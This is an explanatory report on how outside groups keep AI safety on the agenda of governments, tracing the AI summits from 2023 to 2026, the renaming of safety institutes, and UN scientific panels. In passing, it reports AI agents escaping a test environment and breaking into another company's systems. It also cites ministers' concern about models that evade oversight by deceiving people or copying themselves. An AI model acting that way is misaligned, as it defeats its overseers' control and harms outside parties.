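# How think tanks, academics and civil society keep AI governance on the agenda when government attention wanes

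## Who are the outside groups, and what does it mean to keep an issue on the agenda?

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, institutions and voluntary practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments are its most powerful participants, but their interest comes and goes. Concern about AI safety rose sharply in 2023, declined over the international summits of 2025 and early 2026, and returned in the second half of 2026. Outside groups kept working on the subject in between. These are organisations and networks that belong neither to a government nor to an AI company, including think tanks, universities, loose networks of experts and campaign groups. It is hard to tell whether their work changed what governments later decided, partly because people use the word "influence" for several different achievements.

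### The basic terms

*AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, defines AI governance broadly to include international agreements, technical standards, summits, the contract terms on which companies license their models, and laws such as the EU's AI Act. Under this definition, a contract clause that forbids customers from using a model for surveillance is governance, although a company can remove the clause much more easily than a government can undo a statute.

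AI safety is narrower than AI governance. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through deliberate misuse or malfunction. People also use the term for the field of research and policy that tries to make AI systems safe. Its concerns include AI systems that help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. A minister can spend a lot of time on AI governance issues such as data centres, copyright and skills, and almost none on AI safety.

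Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the category by what systems can do, with no set threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them, and its boundary moves as the technology does. A rule for frontier AI drafted two years before a government wants it will therefore go out of date unless someone keeps revising it.

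Four sets of institutions come up repeatedly:

- The AI summit series is a run of intergovernmental meetings at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with Geneva to follow in June 2027.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
- The UN scientific panel, in full the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence on AI for the UN's member states.
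- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum in which governments and others discuss AI policy.

### Four kinds of outside group

Think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution in Washington, employ researchers to study public policy and make recommendations. On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, Brookings published *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary in which Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued against a single world regulator for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General and the leaders of OpenAI had called for such a body, but Kerry and his colleagues preferred a web of overlapping forums. Kerry had earlier worked on the overhaul of ICANN, which manages internet domain names, first as a government official and later as a lawyer. People with careers like his know whom to call in a ministry, and those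 contacts may matter as much as the papers they write.

University institutes do some of the same work. One example is the Tech & Global Affairs Innovation Hub at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), who both advise the hub, report in *Civil Society* that a coalition including it ran two public consultations for the Paris summit and collected more than 11,000 contributions. Academics also have a reputation for not taking sides. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, a working paper on the climate negotiations that followed the Kyoto Protocol, found that government delegates valued academics as advisers for their neutrality as well as their expertise.

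An expert network has few or no staff of its own. Its members hold jobs elsewhere and meet to compare views or write something together. The AI Dialogues, three meetings that Renaissance Numérique organised in 2024, brought together more than 60 people from universities, civil society, policy and industry. Renaissance Numérique counts as an outsider, but the participants who work for companies would not.

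Campaign groups try to influence officials through public pressure, often after investigating an issue themselves. The human rights organisation Amnesty International worked with AI Forensics, a group that examines opaque algorithms, to investigate how TikTok's recommender system might affect teenagers' health. They published their findings in November 2023, and the press covered them. In February 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. The findings may have influenced the Commission, but the order of events would be the same if it had already been preparing its case. Although this case concerns a recommender system, it is just as difficult to establish whether campaigns influence policy on frontier AI.

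The borders between the four kinds are loose. Renaissance Numérique counts academics, trade unions and whistleblowers as part of civil society, where other writers keep the term for structured organisations. Nor do outside groups want the same things. Some would like binding international rules soon, while the Brookings commentary called attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. (They also differ in who pays them, which affects how far they can speak for anyone else.)

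### Why multilateral bodies are a mixed case

A multilateral body is an organisation whose members are governments, such as the UN, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) or the International Telecommunication Union. Governments approve these bodies' budgets and write their mandates, so a UN office doesn't belong in the same category as Amnesty International. But the bodies' staff and expert panels have contracts, deadlines and reporting duties that don't lapse when a president or prime minister stops mentioning AI. Once a mandate exists, the work continues unless someone decides to stop it.

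The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of outside groups helping to keep an issue on the agenda with government support. Governments asked for it at Bletchley Park in 2023, though no single multilateral body runs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, nine of the fourteen people in its secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the British Crown holds the copyright. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and many of them come from outside groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Stanford and Oxford. The second edition appeared in February 2026, well after leaders had turned to other aspects of AI.

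This kind of arrangement restricts what a panel can say. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, whereas a think tank can recommend whatever it likes. The arrangement also protects a panel only partly, because the governments that created it can cut its funding or let its mandate expire. A multilateral body can outlast a dip in its members' interest, but it is less likely to survive their hostility.

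### Four things that pass for influence

The agenda is the set of issues to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. What they decide about those issues is separate, and so is what they later carry out. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review of the research for Brookings, keeps these stages apart because many issues reach the agenda and go no further, and many adopted policies fall short in practice. For outside groups it helps to split the matter four ways:

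1. Getting an issue noticed. Officials start, or continue, to treat something as a problem that is theirs to solve.
2. Supplying a proposal. An official who wants to act finds a workable idea, a definition or a draft clause that somebody else wrote.
3. Changing a decision. A government does something that it would otherwise not have done, or does it differently.
4. Seeing that the decision is carried out. Someone checks, after the announcement, whether the ministry or the company did what it promised.

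Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. A group can get press coverage for a year without having a draft to offer, or write a clause that experts admire but ministers never read. Only the third is influence in the strict sense, and it is the hardest to show because it requires a claim about what would have happened without the group's work.

Participants in the AI Dialogues described outside groups' room to act as a U-shaped curve. When an institution is setting its agenda, civil society can hold events, publish joint statements and mobilise the press. At formal approval it can do much less, beyond meeting privately with members of parliament or, in some standards bodies, voting. Its options widen again at the review stage, when groups can publish reports on what isn't working. Renaissance Numérique adds that the curve varies, since outsiders may also have little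 say over the agenda when a standards committee meets behind closed doors. The curve is based on participants' impressions, not measurements, but if it is roughly right, most of what outside groups can point to will come from the agenda-setting and review stages.

Signé describes a 2024 study in which Schiff compared social media posts about AI with the agenda of the US Congress. Public attention to AI in general came before lawmakers' attention. When Schiff separated the topics, this pattern held for the economic side of AI but not for its ethical side, even though lawmakers were talking about ethics more and more. One reading is that politicians pick up the public signals that suit what they already care about. A group that wants lawmakers to notice safety can't assume that public discussion of AI in general will be enough.

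"Keeping an issue on the agenda" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, officials keep giving the issue serious attention because outsiders press them to. In the weak sense, the issue drops off the agenda, but people outside government maintain the evidence, drafts and relationships needed to bring it back quickly. The weak sense is more plausible, for reasons the political scientist John Kingdon set out in 1984.

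### Kingdon's model

Kingdon studied how issues gained and lost attention in the US federal government. He found three separate processes, or "streams", each running at its own pace. In the textbook account, by contrast, officials spot a problem, ask the civil service for options and choose the best.

The first stream is problems, of which there are always far more than officials can attend to. Which ones they take up depends on crises, new figures, complaints about existing programmes and persuasive storytelling. The second stream is proposals, which researchers, officials and interest groups circulate and modify for years. A proposal survives if it looks technically workable, fits the values of specialists in the field, costs a tolerable amount, and might be acceptable to the public and elected politicians. The third stream is politics, which covers elections, changes of personnel, the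 national mood and the balance of organised interests.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will are all present. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many windows open but most close before anyone uses them. They also stress that the proposal usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent, because attention moves on faster than anyone can design a serious policy. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who then connect a waiting proposal to a suddenly urgent problem. They may be politicians, lobbyists, academics or the heads of campaign groups. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) point out that different sets of people define problems, develop solutions and fight for their adoption,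 so a single organisation seldom does all three.

Cairney and Zahariadis also infer from the model that attention may grow and last only when officials know that a solution already exists. If so, writing proposals during a quiet period both prepares for the window and makes the problem easier for officials to take up.

Later scholars found the model incomplete in ways that matter for AI. Kingdon mostly explained how issues reach the agenda. Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé reviews, split the policy window into one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted, where vetoes and party numbers matter. Researchers have also applied the model to the EU and the UN, but international agreements are harder still because they need the right political conditions in several countries at once.

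Critics also question how rigorously scholars use Kingdon's model. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found that only 334 of the 3,459 journal articles citing the model from 2014 to 2022 applied it. Scholars who do apply it define its terms differently, and if the definitions are loose enough, anyone can find a "window" behind any decision after it has happened.

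### Two explanations of the same events

The central hypothesis, drawn from Kingdon's model, is that outside groups rarely create a policy window for AI governance but can have a proposal, a contact or a text ready when one opens. If so, their work in the quiet years matters a good deal, even though it will look fruitless at the time. But any year without results can pass for preparation, so the hypothesis is meaningful only if officials actually used what the groups had prepared when the window opened.

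The rival hypothesis is that events and state interests, not outside groups, explain the outcomes. On this view, a cyberattack or an alarming new model frightens leaders into acting, and what they can agree on depends on what the United States, China and a few others want. Outside groups have published papers on every side of the question, so some paper will always resemble the result. In one think tank's own analysis, which supports this view, Kerry and colleagues argue that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China because no broader consensus is possible unless those two agree. The Paris summit also fits. The public consultation beforehand showed strong support for robust regulation, but Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro recount that leaders used their summit speeches to promote their national industries, and that the US and UK refused to sign the final declaration.

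Birkland, however, found in 1998 that dramatic events do not open policy windows by themselves. In Signé's summary, an event's effects can depend on how clear its causes are, whether the public already cares, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. This is evidence that preparation helps, but it isn't conclusive, since organised groups may gather in the fields where governments were already inclined to act.

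AI companies complicate both accounts. Khanal and colleagues, also covered in Signé's review, describe the largest technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote certain problems, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. If having a text ready matters most when a policy window opens, the text under consideration may well come from a company.

The two hypotheses could each explain a different part of a decision. State interests might determine whether a government acts at all, while a draft an outside group has already written might determine what the rule contains. If so, the most useful evidence would be details that the government could just as easily have chosen differently, such as an unusual definition or a reporting deadline that appeared in the group's draft before it appeared in the law. A law that merely follows a crisis and has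 outside groups' approval fits either hypothesis.

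## How has government attention to AI safety risen and fallen since 2023, and why?

Governments have paid increasing attention to AI since 2023, even while their attention to AI safety fell and then recovered. The declarations signed at the four AI summits give the clearest record of the fall. They come at fairly regular intervals, and many countries signed several of them. They are still a rough gauge, because a text that ninety governments can accept will usually be blander than one that only ten must accept.

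### What governments signed at the four summits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published for 28 countries and the EU, describes the potential for frontier AI to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because someone misuses a model on purpose or because a model doesn't act as its makers intended. The signatories, including China and the United States, were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies suited to those risks, including tools for safety testing.

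Six months later in Seoul, governments were more specific. In a statement included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Australian government's collection of summit texts, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China signed neither this statement nor the shorter leaders' declaration, which came from ten countries and the EU.

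AI safety shrank to one paragraph in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris. The statement sets six priorities, on matters such as access to AI, jobs and market concentration. The word "safe" appears in one of them, in a list of seven adjectives. In three later sentences on trust and safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". The statement does not mention the thresholds that ministers had wanted to discuss by the time of the Paris summit.

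The published list of signatories to the Paris statement has 57 states, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, and includes China and India. Six countries that signed at Bletchley are not on it: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, describes different reasons for the British and American refusals in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. According to a report in the Times, the US had demanded that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. Observers attributed the US refusal partly to the language on diversity and inclusion.

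A year later, the words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" no longer appeared in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The closest passage is a short section on "secure and trusted AI", in which the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and welcomed a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for voluntary use. Almost anyone could sign such a text, and the first list had 89 endorsers, including the US, China, the UK, Russia and Iran. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

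AI companies moved in the same direction. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares the promises companies made in New Delhi with those they had made in Seoul. In Seoul they had promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded them. In New Delhi they promised to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Meanwhile, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be "a couple of years away".

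| Summit | What the text contains on frontier risks | Who signed | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm, from misuse or loss of control | 28 countries and the EU | About 100 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe-risk thresholds, weapons, evasion of oversight | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | No comparable figure |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific; one paragraph on trust and safety | 57 states, plus international and private organisations | Over 1,000 |
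| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | 89 countries and organisations, later 91 | 600,000 recorded |

The attendance figures come from a Brookings commentary, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), and should be compared with care, because Bletchley was a closed meeting, whereas New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation and included a large trade exhibition. A second Brookings commentary, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), puts attendance at New Delhi at 300,000, which differs from the first estimate by a factor of two. Even so, the figures show that public and commercial interest in AI was growing while safety was dropping out of the official texts.

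### Three institutes lose the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

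For frontier risks, Kyle seems to have been largely right. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, he cited the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and argued that ministers had to consider dangers arising "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This is the old concern about loss of control under a name that sounds more like policing. The institute also gained a new team on criminal misuse.

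The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which leaves less room for dangers that nobody has yet observed. The department also told CAISI to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries.

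People disagreed at the time about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that the Harvard Kennedy School excerpted, saw a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, stressed that the institute's core mission would continue because it had support from both parties, industry and the public. The politics had changed, as Carvao argued, but the testing went on, as MacKenzie had said it would. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

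The network that connects the national institutes also changed its name in December 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members later met in Seoul to work on common testing methods, as the UK institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Three bodies had dropped "safety" from their names within ten months, but none had closed, so government attention fell less steeply than speeches and titles suggested.

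### Why attention to safety fell

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern that he called the issue-attention cycle. His essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, was about American concern for the environment, but he thought that many domestic problems went through the same five stages:

1. Before the problem is famous. The problem exists, and may already be bad, but only specialists worry about it.
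2. Alarmed discovery. Some event brings the problem to public notice, and people are confident that society can solve it soon.
3. Counting the cost. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that some groups, often large ones, would have to give something up.
4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer issue reaches its own second stage.
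5. Afterwards. The problem is in limbo, with less attention than before but usually more than at the start. Institutions that governments set up during the excitement carry on working, and the issue can recapture public interest from time to time.

The fifth stage describes AI safety in 2025 rather well. Governments had created testing institutes and commissioned an international scientific report when enthusiasm was high, and both survived after it faded. Complaints about burdensome regulation also resemble the third stage.

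Downs's fourth stage, in which the public tires of a problem and turns to something else, fits less well. Officials were more excited about AI in 2025 than ever, mostly because of what it might do for their economies. They turned from safety to other aspects of the same technology, so we need to explain why they put the economic side first.

Elections are part of the reason. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh admits in the RUSI commentary that he and many others working on AI safety had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. A year after Paris, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Britain also changed government, in July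 2024, but its new ministers kept more of their predecessors' approach than the Trump administration did.

The pursuit of investment also drew government attention away from safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, lists investments that governments and companies announced around the time of the Paris summit, including OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, $137 billion from the Bank of China for AI infrastructure, and $112 billion in commitments to France. In New Delhi, the Indian government announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure. Leaders courting investors on this scale have an obvious reason not to talk about catastrophe at the same time. Competition between states adds to the pressure, because a country that slows down for safety fears that its rivals will not. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026)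 argued that the appetite for international cooperation was waning as US and Chinese laboratories raced each other.

Attention to safety also depends partly on the summit's host, who chooses the theme, the programme and usually the title. President Macron used the Paris meeting to present a French and European alternative to American and Chinese leadership in AI. Campos and Touzet describe banners in the main hall with the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and a programme with no slot for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Experts used nearby hotels to present their work on security threats, and the organisers put the discussion of the international scientific report in a back room. India wanted to promote models trained on Indian data and to protect an outsourcing industry that automation might damage. It arranged its summit around seven broad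 themes, such as skills, science and energy efficiency.

Government attention to AI safety began to decline before the change of government in Washington. The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 were already looking forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" in France, so the French had dropped "safety" from the title about six months before Trump won the election. The same leaders had also begun to describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, whereas the Bletchley meeting had put safety first. The hosts' priorities, and the economic hopes behind them, probably started the change. The new US administration then made it much harder to reverse, since no text on frontier risks would mean much without American support.

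The size of the summits is a weaker explanation. Texts with more signatories tend to be less detailed, and the most detailed statement of the four, the ministers' text from Seoul, did not need China's agreement. But China had signed a warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so a rival power's participation does not by itself rule out strong language.

### The case for the broader summits

Some who attended the New Delhi summit would object to calling this shift a "decline". In *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, Brookings researchers argue that the turn towards spreading AI reflects what much of the world wants. Many countries fear that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut them out of the technology. On this view, the early summits were the exception. The hundred or so people who met at Bletchley Park came from 28 countries, with mostly rich ones in the lead, and had no special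 right to decide what everyone else should worry about. The Bletchley signatories had themselves promised to help developing countries and narrow the digital divide.

The Brookings researchers also think that safety stayed on the agenda in a more practical form. Bengio presented the second international scientific report in New Delhi, and several panels discussed how to test models that had become too capable for existing benchmarks. The US also endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris, which the researchers take as a hint that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. Even if they are right, the gain is modest, because the declaration contained almost no demands on the countries that endorsed it.

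The New Delhi summit was open to the public but gave outside groups little say, which is a more awkward problem for this defence. Alanoca and Okolo welcome the less Western agenda but still regard the summit as a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who complained that the main discussions excluded civil society on the day the technology executives appeared. Nelson was speaking on a panel held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. The summit's dates also clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. People who wanted to discuss safety or ethics increasingly did so at side events, some of which have since become regular gatherings.

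The UN's Global Dialogue provides better evidence of what governments want. Its first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, academics and civil society. Six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they lack) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

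This supports the defenders of the broader summits in one respect. If governments as a group care most about capacity, the New Delhi agenda fairly reflected their wishes and was not simply the work of an ambitious host. The result isn't surprising, since most UN members are developing countries, and it doesn't show that their citizens agree. The other groups may not speak for the public either, because people choose whether to write to a UN consultation, and those who worry about AI have more reason to do so. A government's first choice also doesn't show how much it cares about its second, and a government that wants data centres may well want safe models to run on them.

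Even so, the split matters for outside groups, because those who press for safety at the UN are asking governments to prioritize something they have ranked lower. A proposal that combines both priorities, such as helping poorer countries test the models they import, may be better received than one about catastrophic risk alone.

### How attention returned in 2026

AI safety began to return to the agenda less than two months after the New Delhi summit. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain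 gain in its ability to find them.

After a year of playing down AI safety, the US government intervened twice in June. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that these and other interventions amount to licensing in practice. The administration justified its policy on security grounds and did not return to the language of AI safety used at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

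Government attention elsewhere was mixed that summer. France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in mid-June. Apart from child safety, the AI discussions there centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. In Geneva, the UN scientific panel presented its first report to the Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting of specialists later that month at which several people thought the report had pushed the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security, while others found the talk in Geneva too abstract. The EU, by contrast, delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

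In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The scientific panel published an account of the incident in September, as the UN General Assembly opened. By then, concern about AI had grown considerably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality.

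Company leaders also began to speak in favour of slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could talk about safety, and Altman replied that such work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September customers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' statements in support of a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

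On 23 September 2026 France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI under British leadership in July 2023 and American leadership in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea chaired another in September 2025, when attention to safety was low elsewhere. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members at that meeting talked mainly about military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules. The 2026 briefing was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York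 University.

The speakers included Bengio, Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their proposals. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI. Altman argued that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

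The governments at the meeting disagreed more than the experts did. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged countries to write common rules within the UN. He had also attended the Paris summit of 2025, so his appeal shows how far one government's emphasis can move in nineteen months. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language article for the news agency Xinhua, that Russia's representative insisted that each state should decide on its own controls, and that China's ambassador asked for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. AI safety was back on the agenda, but these positions leave little room for a joint decision.

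In the General Assembly's annual debate, which ended on 28 September, 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, noted that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights. But the count covers all mentions of AI, so it would include a president who hopes AI will improve public services as well as one who fears losing control of it. Many speakers expressed both hopes and fears, and access for developing countries was a prominent theme. The Security Council briefing is stronger evidence of concern about safety, although it took only one determined member to convene it.

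The renewed interest lasted into the autumn. In early October the Center on International Cooperation described activity on several levels, from coalitions of like-minded states to a narrow agreement between the US and China on AI incidents. At the end of that month the French foreign minister was still looking back on the Council session (Puel, 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*). Governments did not necessarily become more open as their interest grew. In early November *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the US government would not explain how its new arrangement for access to models works.

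Two meetings in 2027 will show whether governments are still interested. The Global Dialogue meets in New York in May for the last session under its current mandate, and the Geneva summit follows in June.

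## How do scientific reports keep AI safety in front of governments?

The UN scientific panel is already scheduled to present its annual report in New York in May 2027. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) made this one of the panel's duties in August 2025, when few leaders were talking about AI safety, so nobody has to persuade a minister to raise the subject again. The report is a scientific assessment, in which a mandated group of experts summarises the evidence for governments. Assessments are probably the most dependable way of bringing AI safety to officials' attention, but it is less clear that they change officials' decisions.

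### How an assessment works

The experts who write an assessment do no new experiments. They read what others have published and judge how much of it to believe. The work usually goes through five steps:

1. Mandate. Governments decide what the experts should assess, how often and for whom. They can also rule things out. The General Assembly limited its AI panel to non-military uses, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons.
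2. Choice of experts. Governments nominate people, or an organisation holds an open call and governments approve the result. Officials may find a report easier to trust if someone from their own region helped to write it.
3. Drafting. Small teams write the chapters and argue over the wording.
4. Review. Outside scientists look for mistakes. Governments, companies and campaign groups may comment too, and a great deal depends on whether the writers have to accept what they say.
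5. Publication. The experts publish on a timetable, preferably just before a meeting at which officials will have to respond.

The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help to choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that scientists stop believing the report if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore it if they have no part in it. The IPCC's solution is slow, with a cycle of six or seven years, but a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved.

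AI experts have given up line-by-line approval of their reports, which lets them publish faster. They had little choice because AI changes so quickly that ChatGPT did not exist seven years before the UN panel's first report.

### Epistemic communities, and what a mandate adds

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. In his 1992 account, the members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. They matter most when officials face a technical problem they don't understand and ask the experts to explain it. The explanation affects what officials take their country's interests to be. The influence lasts if members then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can write their shared beliefs into routine policy.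 Haas's cases included pollution in the Mediterranean and the ozone layer.

AI researchers fit this description only in part. At a meeting with journalists in New York on 21 September 2026, several members of the UN panel criticised others in the field for frightening the public, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolations. The worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control, are mostly extrapolations. AI researchers therefore can't offer governments the single agreed diagnosis that Haas's theory depends on.

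A mandate can partly make up for this, because experts who disagree can still deliver a report on time. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. But in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and insisted on a recorded vote on its members. The US lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its objection could have prevented consensus in August, but it came too late to stop the panel, which first met in early March.

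The panel's future is not guaranteed, however. Its members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027. Even with a valid mandate, the panel could run short of money, because the resolution requires the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate.

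### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired the *International AI Safety Report* since governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the one in New Delhi. The team also published two short updates in October and November 2025, because the field changes a lot in a year. Governments therefore had a new report on AI safety at every summit after Bletchley, whatever the host wanted to discuss.

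Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. According to Bengio and colleagues, specialists checked early drafts by a team of more than 30 writers. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, about thirty civil-society organisations and eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The civil-society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate, so no government or company could remove a sentence.

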